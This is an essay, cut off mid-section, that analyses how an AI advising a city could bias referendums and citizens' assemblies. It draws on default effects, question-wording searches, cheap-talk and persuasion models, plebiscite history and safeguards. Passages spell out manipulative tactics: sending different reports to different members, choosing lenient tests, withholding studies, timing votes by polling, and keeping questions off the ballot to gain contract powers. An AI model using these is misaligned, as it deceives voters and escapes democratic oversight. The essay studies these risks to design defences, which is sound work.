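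*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. For two options that would otherwise be equally popular, that corresponds to about 63% of people choosing an option when it is preselected and 37% when the other one is. The effects varied widely between studies, and some later research has found smaller ones.

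These numbers don't apply to referendums. When someone ignores a pension form, the default decides whether they get a pension plan. Someone who ignores a referendum has abstained, and in most referendums an abstention counts for neither side, though it can help the status quo where the law sets a minimum turnout. The remaining effect is a preference for the status quo among people who do vote, which is closer to what Barber and colleagues measured, at 5 to 8 points.

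An AI that runs a consultation by phone could give the vote a default option, like those on forms. Suppose it tells residents that it will record them as supporting the draft plan unless they reply by Friday. If 30% never reply, and those who do reply oppose the plan by 60% to 40%, the AI will record 58% support. Few people would accept this in a referendum, but residents of a city that votes by app might accept it as a convenience for routine monthly decisions.

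### The Brexit question

British law requires the Electoral Commission, an independent body that sets standards for elections, to advise Parliament on whether voters will understand a proposed referendum question. In a 2015 bill, the government proposed to ask "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No".

The Electoral Commission (2015) hired the research agency GfK to test the proposed EU referendum question on members of the public in 5 focus groups, 24 in-depth interviews and 65 shorter ones. It also consulted campaigners, academics and plain-language experts. People understood the question easily, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining and because "yes" was the answer for the status quo. The Commission judged that the question was not significantly leading. It worried more that people on the losing side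 would see the question as unfair and doubt the result, especially if the country voted to remain. It therefore recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing "Yes" and "No" with a full answer for each side. The 2016 ballot used that wording (What UK Thinks, *Guide to the EU Referendum*).

About a hundred conversations and discussions can reveal which words strike people as unfair, but not how many votes those words would move. Two polling companies had come closer to measuring this by giving each half of a sample a different version of the question. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* reports that the lead for staying in fell from 18 points to 10 in ICM's poll when "yes" became "remain", and from 27 to 18 in a similar test by ComRes.

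The polls are too weak to show that the two-sided question decided the 2016 referendum, which Leave won by just under 4 points. If about 500 people answered each version, chance alone would produce a difference as big as ICM's in roughly one poll in six. Two polls with shifts in the same direction are better evidence, but both took place a year before the vote, and the Fresno result suggests that wording matters less after an intense campaign. The new answers also gave the campaigns their names, which may have had effects that no poll could measure in advance.

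### Choosing among thousands of wordings

The Commission tested questions to find one that wouldn't favour either side. An AI could test far more questions and settle on one that favours a side, even if it wasn't aiming for a particular result. For example, an AI told to minimise blank answers might choose whatever phrasing makes "yes" easiest to say.

Suppose the AI drafts many versions of the flood-plain question for a citywide referendum, all of which a fair-minded editor would accept. Suppose also that the share of "yes" votes they would produce follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The version that would get the most "yes" votes would then beat the average by about 1.5 points if the AI drafts 10 versions, 2.5 if it drafts 100, and 3.2 if it drafts 1,000. Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 only roughly doubles the gain, so fast drafting alone doesn't help the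 AI steer the vote very much.

Finding the best version is the hard part. If 100 people answer each version, the sampling error is about 5 points, five times as large as the real differences. Testing 1,000 versions would take 100,000 people, and the winner would lead mostly by luck, with an expected real advantage of only about 0.6 points. Ho and Imai give a similar warning about research on ballot order. Someone who runs seven independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, has a 52% chance of at least one.

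A better search tests the parts of the question instead of whole questions. Say the text contains ten small choices, such as "homes" or "housing", and whether the cost comes before or after the number of homes. In each case one version raises the "yes" vote by half a point and the other lowers it by half a point. That makes 1,024 possible questions. If the AI mixes the versions at random, every respondent helps to test all ten choices at once. With 10,000 respondents, the sampling error on each comparison is 1 point, the same as the true difference, so the AI picks the more favourable version about 84% of the time. Its expected gain is

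10 × 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.16) ≈ 3.4 points.

A plan that would have failed with 47% of the vote now passes. Yet each of the ten choices looks harmless, and a watchdog surveying people to test just one of them would need nearly 80,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect at the usual 5% significance level.

The half-point effects are invented, and the sum assumes that they add up and that effects seen in a survey also occur in the real vote. In a hard-fought referendum they probably wouldn't. The wording experiments described above compared only two or three versions each, so none of them measured what a search like this could achieve. In the assembly of 40, a gain of 3.4 points is about 1.4 votes. The danger is greatest in a large vote with little campaigning, where few people have heard of the question before they read it.

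An AI might also predict how people would answer instead of surveying 10,000 of them. If its predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, picking the best of 1,000 versions would gain about 1.6 points instead of 3.2, at almost no cost. The city can ask to see the records of a survey, but predictions leave a record only if someone has set up the AI to keep one.

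## What can an adviser do who knows more than the voters?

Voters can read a ballot question and judge whether it is slanted, but few can check a flood model. If the city's AI has read every survey of the river and the forty residents have read only its briefing, the residents have to decide how far to trust it. Legislatures have long been in this position with the agencies that work for them. A defence ministry knows what its ships cost to build, and parliament relies mostly on the ministry for that information.

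### An agency that knows its own costs

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that the head of an agency tries to get the largest possible budget, because salary, reputation, power and the ability to change things all tend to grow with it. The agency offers the legislature a year's output for a year's budget, to take or leave as a whole, instead of selling its services one at a time. Its only constraint is that it must deliver what it promises.

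In Niskanen's worked example, the first unit of a service is worth about 200 to the public, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The average cost of a unit starts at 75 and rises by 0.25 with every unit supplied. A competitive industry would supply 100 units at a total cost of 10,000. The public values those units at 15,000, so it gains 5,000. The agency supplies 167 units for 19,444, which is what they are worth to the public, so the public gains nothing. The last units cost much more than anyone would pay for them separately, but the all-or-nothing offer bundles them with early units that people value highly. An auditor would find no waste, because the agency needs its whole budget to produce that much.

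Niskanen expanded the model into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), which concluded that most agencies are too large and grow too fast. In the model, only the agency knows what its services really cost.

The main criticism is that Niskanen's legislature hardly does anything. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, pointed out that it reveals the most it would pay for each level of service and then lets the agency choose. Real legislatures make the final decision themselves, and they can set the terms on which they ask for information. In Miller and Moe's model, a committee pays a flat price per unit. It can either reveal how much it would buy at each price, or hide this and make the agency state how much it would supply at each price. Putting Niskanen's numbers into their formulas gives these results:

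| | Units | Budget | Public's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency makes an all-or-nothing offer | 167 | 19,444 | 0 |
| Committee reveals its demand | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Committee hides its demand | 83 | 7,986 | 5,208 |

An agency that must say how much it will supply at each price, before the committee picks one, reports its true costs out of self-interest. It gets the biggest budget by promising as much as each price will cover, so its promises reveal what each quantity costs. But this depends on the agency wanting a big budget. A contractor who wants profit would submit a different schedule, and the committee would buy too little.

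Legislatures can also audit agencies and threaten to penalise deception. *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1985) models an agency that misreports its programmes to a legislature that expects deception and monitors the agency. In the model, even imperfect monitoring reduced deception, and a risk-averse agency head deceived less when the penalty or the legislature's demand was hard to predict.

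Legislatures have these defences, but an electorate has few of them. Miller and Moe thought Niskanen's model was probably most realistic when a school board asks voters to approve a tax, as in Oregon, because large electorates are fairly passive. An AI that advises a city before a referendum would have the same kind of audience. A citizens' assembly is somewhere between a legislature and an electorate, since its members can at least ask questions.

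### What a biased adviser can credibly report

Suppose the AI has nothing to gain from a budget but leans slightly towards building. How much can members learn from it? *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies this problem for cheap talk, economists' term for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't verify.

Suppose the share of the flood plain that is safe to build on could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Members want to build on exactly the safe share. The AI knows that share but favours building on 0.1 more, and members know about this bias. If they believed whatever number it reported, it would do best to add 0.1 to the truth. If they subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would add 0.2, and any further correction would lead it to exaggerate more, so no exact figure it reports can be credible.

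A vaguer report can be. Let the AI report only whether the safe share is below or above some cutoff *x*. Members who hear "below" will build on the middle of that range, *x*/2, and members who hear "above" will build on (1 + *x*)/2. The AI has no reason to lie if, when the truth is exactly *x*, it likes both results equally. It would then want *x* + 0.1, so the two results must be equally far from that:

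(*x* + 0.1) − *x*/2 = (1 + *x*)/2 − (*x* + 0.1), which gives *x* = 0.3.

The AI can credibly report "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and members build on 0.15 or 0.65 of the land. It can't credibly be more precise, because the same condition applies at every cutoff and makes each range 0.4 longer than the one before it. Three such ranges won't fit between 0 and 1. With a bias of 0.05, three ranges fit. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no cutoff is credible, and the AI's advice is worthless however much it knows. Declaring the bias doesn't solve the problem, because members in this example know its exact size from the start.

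The AI loses from this too. If each side's loss is the squared distance between the decision and what it wanted, members lose 0.083 on average with no advice, 0.031 with the two-way report and nothing with the exact truth. The AI loses 0.041 on average with the two-way report and 0.010 with the exact truth. An AI that could not lie would therefore be better both for members and for whoever gave it the bias.

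By the same calculation, members lose 0.010 if they let the AI choose how much to build, about a third of what they lose if they listen to it and decide for themselves. In this example, handing over the decision is better for them as long as the bias is below about 0.29, which is awkward for anyone who wants the assembly to decide.

Legislatures hand over some power for reasons like this. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) argue that a legislature would restrict its own right to amend a committee's proposals because doing so gives the committee more reason to study the subject. Both the legislature and the committee may gain from the better-informed policy, even though the committee tilts it toward its own preferences.

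In the flood-plain example, this bargain can work if the adviser has to do a laborious study before it knows anything. Studying is worth 0.053 to an adviser that can only advise and 0.083 to one that will make the decision. If the effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.07, the adviser will study only in return for the power to decide, and members are better off granting it. An AI that can read the hydrology reports in a few minutes needs no such reward. The remaining problem is credibility, which an honest adviser solves without taking the decision away from the members.

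*Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) lists three other ways to get more information from a biased expert: longer communication, additional experts, or a contract. For an AI, the closest equivalent to a contract is probably the scoring its developers use in training, which the assembly doesn't control.

### Leaving things out

An honest adviser can still leave things out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, distinguishes cheap talk from situations in which people can withhold information but can't lie. An AI trained never to state a falsehood would be in the second situation.

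A sceptical audience can work out what such an adviser is withholding. Suppose a surveyor grades the site from 1, certain to flood, to 10, completely safe. The AI favours building and may withhold the grade. If members took silence to mean an average grade of 5.5, the AI would publish any grade of 6 or more. Silence would then mean a grade from 1 to 5, or 3 on average, so the AI would publish a 4 or a 5 as well. The same reasoning repeats until the AI has reason to withhold only a 1, so members can infer a 1 from silence.

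*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that a decision maker who reasons strategically, and who knows both what information matters and what the adviser wants, may not need a rival adviser to get the facts. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, even competition between advisers is not generally enough. In laboratory versions of the game, people tend not to be suspicious enough when an adviser withholds information.

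Perfect scepticism also fails if members don't know whether the AI has anything to disclose. Suppose the site has a 70% chance of being safe, and members will approve the houses if they think that chance is at least 50%. There is a 20% chance that the AI has found a reliable study. If the study shows that the site is safe, the AI publishes it, and otherwise it keeps quiet. Members who hear nothing should lower their estimate only from 70% to 65%, because the AI most likely found no study. So they approve the houses, even when the AI has proof that the houses will flood. This seems close to the real situation of forty residents and an AI that has searched thousands of documents.

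### Choosing the test

An adviser that publishes everything it finds can also steer a decision by choosing how to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result truthfully to a judge, who knows how the investigation works. We can apply the example's numbers to the flood plain. The site has a 30% chance of being safe, members approve building if they think it is at least 50% likely to be safe, and the AI, which wants approval, chooses the test.

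With no test, members refuse. With a perfect test they approve 30% of the time. The AI does better with a test that every safe site passes and some unsafe ones pass too. If an unsafe site passes with probability *q*, the overall chance of a pass is 0.3 + 0.7*q*, and the chance that a site which has passed is safe is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

Members will approve as long as this is at least 0.5, so *q* can be as high as 3/7, or about 43%. The chance of approval is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, which means the AI has doubled it from 0.3 without lying or hiding anything.

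No test can get members to approve more than 60% of the time. Their estimates after the test must average 30%, the estimate they started with. If they approved more than 60% of the time, and were at least 50% confident whenever they did, the average would be above 30%.

Out of a hundred such sites, members would approve the 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. They would decide correctly 70 times, which is no better than refusing every site without a test. In practice the AI might get this result by simulating a milder flood, which more unsafe sites would pass.

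Scepticism doesn't help members here, because they already know the odds, the design of the test and the AI's aim. Committing to a higher standard would help. If the AI knew that they would approve a site only when it was at least 90% likely to be safe, its best test would pass only about 3 of the 70 unsafe sites. But members would find it hard to keep to that standard when the test put a site's chance of being safe at 60% and families were waiting for homes.

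The adviser also needs to know what its audience believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how likely the judge thinks guilt is before hearing the evidence. In the flood-plain example, even a small error about members' beliefs would matter a great deal, because the best test leaves no margin. If members started at 25% instead of 30%, a pass would raise their estimate to only 44%, and they would refuse every time. A human official who isn't sure what members think has to choose a stricter test to be safe. An AI that has answered members' questions for three weekends may be able to judge their beliefs accurately enough not to need one.

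### When a majority loses from accurate information

The test in the example above leaves the members no worse off, but a public test can harm an electorate. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) showed that a politician who designs such a test can target different winning coalitions with different results. Under simple majority rule, a majority of voters may then be worse off than with no test.

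An extreme case shows how this is possible. Suppose that building on the flood plain will push floodwater into one of three equally populous neighbourhoods, and nobody knows which. Each neighbourhood gains 1 from the new homes if it stays dry and loses 3 if it floods. Each neighbourhood's expected payoff is therefore (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 3) = −1/3, so everyone votes against building.

Now the AI commissions a study that shows exactly where the water will go. Two neighbourhoods learn that they will stay dry, and they outvote the third. The plan passes whichever neighbourhood will flood, so commissioning the study ensures the passage of a plan that all three expected to lose from. They would have done better to agree in advance not to have the study.

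A rule that the AI must be accurate wouldn't prevent this, because the study is accurate, complete and well designed. Requiring a three-quarters majority would, because the two dry neighbourhoods hold only two-thirds of the votes. Alonso and Câmara work out when a majority of voters would prefer a supermajority rule, or even unanimity, for this kind of reason. But such a rule also makes a bad default outcome harder to change.

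### How legislatures watch their experts

Legislatures rely heavily on procedure to control expert agencies. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) argued that elected politicians use administrative law to keep control of policy. An agency that has to announce a proposed rule, take comments and justify its choice with evidence can't easily present the legislature with a policy that is already settled. Reporting duties work in a similar way when backed by penalties. In January 2015 the American road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

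A city could require its AI to publish the list of documents it consulted, and to publish the design of any test before running it. The list would make members' scepticism much more useful again, because they would know that a study existed and could ask why the briefing left it out. Publishing the design early does less against a lenient test, which can influence the vote even when everyone understands how lenient it is. To prevent that, the city needs to let someone other than the AI choose the test.

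Procedures don't always give power to the people they are supposed to help. Neal Woods surveyed American state administrators about requirements for cost-benefit analysis, risk assessment and economic impact analysis. Where agencies had to produce these analyses, administrators reported that elected politicians had less influence over their rules. The survey measured perceptions, and states may have imposed the requirements on agencies that were already hard to control. Still, requiring analysis could easily strengthen whoever produces it, and an AI can write a 400-page risk assessment more easily than forty residents can read one.

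Other people can do some of the watching. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) contrasted "police patrols", in which legislators inspect samples of an agency's work, with "fire alarms", rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain. Under the second method, legislators step in only after a complaint. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, and that critics who saw few patrols had mistaken this preference for neglect.

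Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, can catch some errors in a flood map, because a resident whose kitchen has flooded can object if the map shows her street as dry. It works much less well when the AI never commissioned a study, because nobody can point to the missing result. Scholars have long disputed whether complaints and inspections teach legislators enough to control their experts. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) contrast scholars who assume that experts will systematically mislead legislators with scholars who assume that oversight is enough to prevent it. They ask when legislators can learn from oversight, which seems the right question to ask about an AI as well.

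### An adviser without a budget

Like an agency, an AI adviser knows more than the people who decide and chooses what to tell them. The comparison fits less well on motive, because an AI has no salary or department and may not want anything like a budget. But the company that sells it may well want one, and would benefit from briefings that recommend more modelling and consultation.

An AI may not be easier to control just because it isn't seeking a budget. The committee in Miller and Moe's model can get an agency to reveal the truth because it knows what the agency wants. But an AI's bias could be an accident of training. For instance, if its trainers rewarded answers that people found encouraging, its briefings might favour whichever option sounds most hopeful. Members who don't know the AI's bias can't tell whether its silence about a survey means good news or bad.

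Penalties are also less useful against an AI. The agency head in Bendor and colleagues' model deceives less because he expects the legislature to penalize him if it catches him, and it isn't clear what would count as a penalty for an AI. But a city can examine an AI in ways that a parliament can't examine a ministry. For example, it can put the same question to a fresh copy with one document removed and see whether the advice changes.

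A more important difference is that one AI may advise every member at once. Legislators hear from their own staff, from lobbyists and from each other, so their mistakes partly cancel out. If each of the forty members had a separate adviser and an independent 30% chance of being misled, the chance that more than half would be misled would be below 1%. If all forty relied on the same AI, that chance would be 30%.

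An AI can also give each member a different report, which doesn't require the conversational skills that experiments on AI persuasion measure. In the earlier example of the test, members need to be 50% sure that the site is safe. If the site is safe, the AI sends all 40 members a "pass". If it is unsafe, the AI can send a pass to 21 members picked at random, just enough for a majority, and a "fail" to the other 19. It can do this in up to 82% of unsafe cases before a pass becomes too weak to persuade the member who receives it. This raises the chance of approval from 60% to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.82, or about 87%.

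This works only on members who vote on their own report and don't think about what the others have received. A cleverer member would notice that her vote can change the result only when the others are almost evenly split, which happens only if the site is unsafe. Members could more easily find out whether the site is safe by comparing reports. A safe site produces forty passes, so a single fail shows that the site is unsafe.

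## What happens when rulers choose when to consult the public?

An adviser works with a vote that someone else has called, but a president who calls a referendum also chooses the question and the date, and the question is often about the president's own powers. This makes such referendums the closest precedent for an AI that consults the public about itself. Suppose the flood-plain AI, after a year of preparing assemblies, proposes that the city let it award building contracts without consulting the public again. The AI would write the question, choose the day and, if the proposal passed, gain the new power.

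Political scientists often use the term "plebiscite" for a popular vote that a ruler chooses to call. Velasco Monje's *Los mecanismos de democracia directa y su uso en contextos autocráticos* explains David Altman's broad distinction between referendums, which citizens bring about, and plebiscites, which governments call. *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* (Penadés and Velasco, 2023) defines a plebiscite as a vote in which the executive controls both the question and the timing. *Dealers of Direct Democracy* (Singh, 2025) cites a dataset in which elected representatives can start a popular vote in 131 countries.

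| Vote | What a Yes approved | Conditions | Yes | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1851 | Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte keeps power and writes a constitution | Martial law in a third of the country, few opposition newspapers left | 92% | He became emperor a year later |
| France, 1962 | Voters elect the president directly | Free parties, fair count, state broadcasting | 62% | A stronger presidency |
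| France, 1969 | New regional assemblies and a weaker Senate | Much as in 1962 | 48% | De Gaulle resigned |
| Chile, 1980 | A constitution and eight more years of Pinochet | No electoral register, parties banned | 67% | Pinochet stayed |
| Chile, 1988 | Another eight years of Pinochet | Register, legal parties, opposition on television | 44% | An open election in 1989 |
| Russia, 2020 | About 200 constitutional amendments | State television in favour, a week of voting | 78% | Putin ran again in 2024 and won |
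| Guinea, 2025 | A constitution that let the junta's leader stand for president | Main opposition parties suspended | 89% | He won the presidency three months later |

### How rulers tilt the vote

Louis-Napoléon consulted the public only after he had seized power. He had won a four-year presidency in 1848, and the constitution barred him from running for a second consecutive term, as *Les "2-Décembre" napoléoniens* (2019) explains. On 2 December 1851 he sent in the army and dissolved parliament. Eighteen days later the French voted on whether to keep him and let him write a new constitution, of which they had seen only an outline. A No vote would not have restored parliament, and nobody could say what would happen instead. Russia's 2020 vote on constitutional amendments also came late. Parliament had passed the amendments and Putin had signed them in March, and bookshops were selling the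 amended constitution before the polls opened in June.

Louis-Napoléon also controlled the campaign. The army voted before everyone else, and the authorities printed only Yes ballots, so opponents had to supply their own. In the Corrèze, officials posted a notice telling anyone who wanted to keep him in power to use a ballot marked "oui". The notice, which *La Révolution de 1848 en Corrèze* reprints, gave opponents no such instruction.

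He may not have needed any of this. The novelist George Sand wrote in 1852 that there had been excessive terror and slander, but that the people would have voted the same way without them. Among peaceful districts, support was about as high under martial law as without it. That comparison is weak, because the government presumably imposed martial law where it expected trouble. But if Sand was right, the coup had already settled most of what the vote was supposed to decide. An AI could create a similar situation, without frightening anyone, just by signing the contracts before the vote.

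Bundling joins something voters want to something they might refuse. Russians could vote only Yes or No on the whole package. It promised regular pension increases and a minimum wage no lower than the cost of living, and it reset the count of Putin's terms so that he could run twice more. Parliament could have raised pensions by ordinary law. Suppose 40% of voters want the reset, and half of the rest dislike it but care more about the pension promise. The package would then get 70%, although the reset alone would lose.

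A ruler can also make voters fear that rejecting a proposal will bring chaos. In 1962 Charles de Gaulle wanted voters to elect future presidents directly, and he called a referendum instead of using the amendment procedure that needed both chambers' consent. A history from the French Senate suggests that he decided just after an attempt on his life that August. It also quotes his culture minister, André Malraux, telling him that his successor had to be able to "save the Republic". De Gaulle then told voters that he would leave office if they said No, or if the Yes majority was weak. Voters who said No risked losing their president, much as Oregon voters who rejected a school budget risked closing a school.

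Threatening voters with what will follow a "no" vote works only if they fear that outcome. In 1958 de Gaulle offered France's colonies a new constitution, and any colony that rejected it would become independent. More than 95% of voters in Guinea rejected it.

Some governments hold a second referendum after voters reject a proposal. Danish voters narrowly rejected the European Union's Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and accepted it in 1993. Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001 and accepted it in 2002, then rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and accepted it in 2009. The governments had obtained exemptions or assurances before the second votes, so the terms weren't quite the same, and people are entitled to change their minds. But none of these governments held a third vote to check whether voters still approved.

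Guinea's recent history suggests that a referendum result can reveal little about public opinion when the ruler runs the vote. In March 2020, according to the official count, 90% of voters approved a constitution that allowed President Alpha Condé a third term. Soldiers under Mamady Doumbouya overthrew him the next year and suspended that constitution. In September 2025, an election authority set up by the junta reported that 89% had approved Doumbouya's replacement. These similar results seem more likely to reflect the rulers' control of the votes than equal public support for both constitutions.

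### Why de Gaulle and Pinochet lost

De Gaulle's 1969 referendum combined a plan to set up an elected assembly in each region with a plan to turn the Senate from a legislative body into an advisory one (Johnson, *Exit de Gaulle*). The regional reform was fairly popular, but the Senate reform made enemies of the senators and of many local politicians, who chose the senators and knew their voters well. Bundling reforms can lose votes as well as win them, because people who dislike one part enough will vote against the whole package.

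In 1969 de Gaulle again promised to resign if he lost the referendum. That had been alarming in 1962, when the Algerian war had only just ended, but by 1969 his former prime minister, Georges Pompidou, had indicated that he would eventually run for president, so voters could expect an orderly succession. De Gaulle had also missed a better time to hold the vote. He announced a referendum during the unrest of May 1968, then postponed it and called parliamentary elections instead, which his party won by a landslide. Ten months later he lost the referendum with 47.6% of the valid votes, according to The Press' *The Final Count* (1969). State broadcasting did not win him the vote, but its use in the campaign was a grievance, and within two days Pinton (1969), in *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une Commission d'enquête*, asked the Senate to investigate it.

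Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since a coup in 1973, lost a vote held under rules his own government had written. The 1980 constitution gave him eight years in office, after which the military junta would name a single candidate for voters to accept or reject. If they rejected the candidate, an open election would follow. In 1985 the constitutional court ruled that an independent electoral tribunal had to oversee the vote. Voter registration reopened and parties became legal again. In the last weeks of the campaign, each side got 15 minutes of television a night. Opposition volunteers ran their own count using results collected from polling stations. On the night of the vote, before the government admitted defeat, the head of the air force told reporters that the No side had won. According to research that Penadés and Velasco cite, Pinochet could have avoided the vote, for example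 by holding parliamentary elections or stepping aside, but he believed he would win.

In both votes the ruler's opponents could organise and reach the public, people outside the ruler's control could check the count, and voters could accept what would follow a No. The first two conditions also held in 1962, when de Gaulle still got 62%, so they make defeat possible but not likely. The biggest change by 1969 was in what would follow a No. Two defeats are too few to show which condition mattered most, but a dictator who fixes the count can declare victory whether or not the other two hold.

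### What the choice of moment is worth

Suppose support for giving the city's AI more power averages 47% and varies over time along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the date of the vote is fixed long in advance, the proposal has about a 23% chance of passing, because support must be more than 3 points, or 0.75 standard deviations, above its average.

Now let the AI choose among six moments. Each has a 77.3% chance of falling short, so the chance that at least one of them offers a majority is

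1 − 0.773⁶ ≈ 0.79.

The AI can take a poll at each moment and call the vote the first time a majority says Yes, so it doesn't have to forecast anything.

The calculation assumes that support at each moment is independent, that the polls are exact, and that opinion doesn't change between the poll and the vote. These assumptions all favour the AI. If support at any two moments has a correlation of 0.5, the 79% falls to about 57%. If the moments are independent but the polls typically miss by 3 points, picking the moment with the highest polled support gives about 63%. A long notice period has a similar effect to an inaccurate poll, because opinion can drift before anyone votes.

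A ruler without polls could have the same 79% chance of winning by holding the vote at each of the six moments and stopping at the first Yes. But the public might see up to five defeats before that, and would probably call the process a farce. A ruler who uses polls to wait for the right moment has the same chance of winning without any public defeats.

### Do these votes help the rulers who call them?

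Most research on votes called by executives starts from the leader's motives. Walker's *The Strategic Use of Referendums* focuses on leaders who want more power, especially over the legislature. Southwell (2004), reviewing the book, writes that leaders can manipulate a referendum through its wording, timing, subject and even the interpretation of its result. In Singh's model, a politician facing re-election may call a vote to gain popularity by winning it, or may call one they will probably lose to get an awkward issue out of the way before the general election.

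Fairly strong evidence links plebiscites to the survival of dictatorships. Penadés and Velasco studied authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008, about 41% of which held at least one plebiscite. Those that had held one had about a 27% lower risk of collapse at any given time, after controlling for wealth, growth, elections and type of regime. Coups became less likely in the years after a plebiscite. Mass protests did too, though the evidence for this is weaker, and both effects faded. Penadés and Velasco think a huge Yes vote helps a regime even when nobody believes the result, because opponents can no longer tell how many people share their views. When Pinochet staged a vote of support in 1978, the underground opposition urged Chileans not to say Yes when they meant No.

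Some of the causation may run from a regime's durability to its use of plebiscites. A regime that lasts longer has more years in which to hold a plebiscite, and a secure ruler may be more willing to risk one. The first explanation is less of a concern than the second because plebiscites tend to come early in a regime's life.

The record is different outside dictatorships. Qvortrup (2017), in *The Rise of Referendums*, finds that populist leaders have generally lost the referendums they pushed for, and that plebiscites in dictatorships have become rarer. Brookings' *Populist and authoritarian referendums* considers it unclear whether referendums serve illiberal leaders well. Penadés and Velasco studied rulers with far more control over the campaign and the count, so these findings don't really contradict theirs. But since populist leaders usually chose when to hold the vote and still lost,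 the findings suggest that choosing the moment helps less than the calculation with perfect polls implies.

### The Venice Commission's code

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, decided to revise its standards for referendums after a run of votes that, in its view, were mostly meant to concentrate power and weaken parliaments. The resulting *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) would rule out several of the devices above.

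Its rule on unity of content requires the parts of a question to be intrinsically connected, so that nobody has to accept one thing to get another. The question must be clear and must not suggest an answer, for instance by mentioning supposed benefits of a Yes. Virginia's "to restore fairness" would probably fail this requirement. An impartial body must approve the wording beforehand and may split a question that combines unrelated matters. Public authorities may say which side they favour but may not spend public money on campaigning, and voters must receive balanced information at least two weeks before the vote. The vote must take place at least four weeks after it is called, and changes to the basic rules shouldn't apply for a year. No executive may use a referendum to get around parliament's role in changing the constitution.

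A ruler can avoid the rule on bundling by adding changes to more chapters. The rule exempts the total revision of a text, since a new constitution can't consist of closely linked parts, and it treats changes to several chapters at once as a total revision. Russia's package changed several chapters, so it would qualify for the exemption.

The code also does little to limit when governments hold votes. When citizens have collected signatures, it says the law should set a deadline for the vote so that officials can't stall. When the executive calls the vote, the code requires notice but lets the executive wait for a favorable month. The code also doesn't forbid a repeat vote after voters reject a proposal. It says that governments should not adopt the rejected text by another route for a while, and it allows but doesn't require the law to block a repeat vote during that time.

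### An AI that decides when to ask

An AI has no army, and a city can keep it away from the ballot boxes, but the advantage of timing carries over more easily. A president's office might commission a poll every few weeks, whereas an AI that answers residents' questions all day has a running estimate of what they think. If it could choose among 24 independent moments instead of six, the chance of finding a majority in the example would be above 99%. Opinion doesn't change fast enough to provide 24 independent moments in two years, but an AI can wait longer than a politician who faces re-election.

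The AI would choose the same dates, even with no desire for power, if it were told to consult residents "when they are ready" or given a target for the share of its proposals that pass.

Fixing the date of a vote in advance removes the advantage of choosing it. The city could give the AI each new power for only two years, so that the power lapses unless voters renew it on a date already set. In the example, this brings the chance of a majority back to 23%. But a fixed date protects the city only if the city can still manage without the AI when the vote comes. If the staff who used to award the contracts have gone, a No vote means that nothing gets built, and the AI is in the same position as de Gaulle in 1962, even though it hasn't threatened anyone. Keeping a workable alternative costs money every year and looks wasteful until the vote.

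Fixed dates don't help with questions that the AI never puts to a vote. Sanjaume-Calvet's *Statehood, referendums, and the plebiscitarian myth* describes two failures of independence votes. In Bougainville, part of Papua New Guinea, 97% voted for independence in 2019, and years later nobody had carried out the result. In Western Sahara, the United Nations promised a vote in 1991 that has never taken place. An AI that obeys every result would have carried out Bougainville's, but it could postpone Western Sahara's vote forever without disobeying any result.

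No AI can ask the public about everything, so someone has to decide which of its choices are important enough for a vote. If the AI decides, it can avoid votes it expects to lose by classifying the contracts involved as routine administration. Altman distinguishes votes that citizens start from votes that governments call. Residents who can force a question onto the ballot don't depend on the AI's judgement of what deserves a vote. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman calls citizen-initiated votes "safety valves", but fears that AI-run campaigns could make them a source of instability. A city would have to set the requirements for calling a vote low enough that residents can raise questions the AI has kept off the ballot, but high enough to prevent other people's AIs from forcing constant votes.

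## How strongly can AI persuade the people who vote?

An AI that controls neither the options nor the date of a vote can still try to persuade voters. Since 2024, researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to discuss politics with chatbots and measured how much their opinions changed. The chatbots are very persuasive in these experiments but have had little visible effect outside them. An official AI adviser would probably work in conditions closer to the experiments.

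### Nine minutes with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December, reports the largest set of experiments. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political statements. The responses came from more than 42,000 people, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. Compared with a control group, they moved by 9.4 points in the average condition. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees, so this doesn't mean that 9.4% of participants changed sides.

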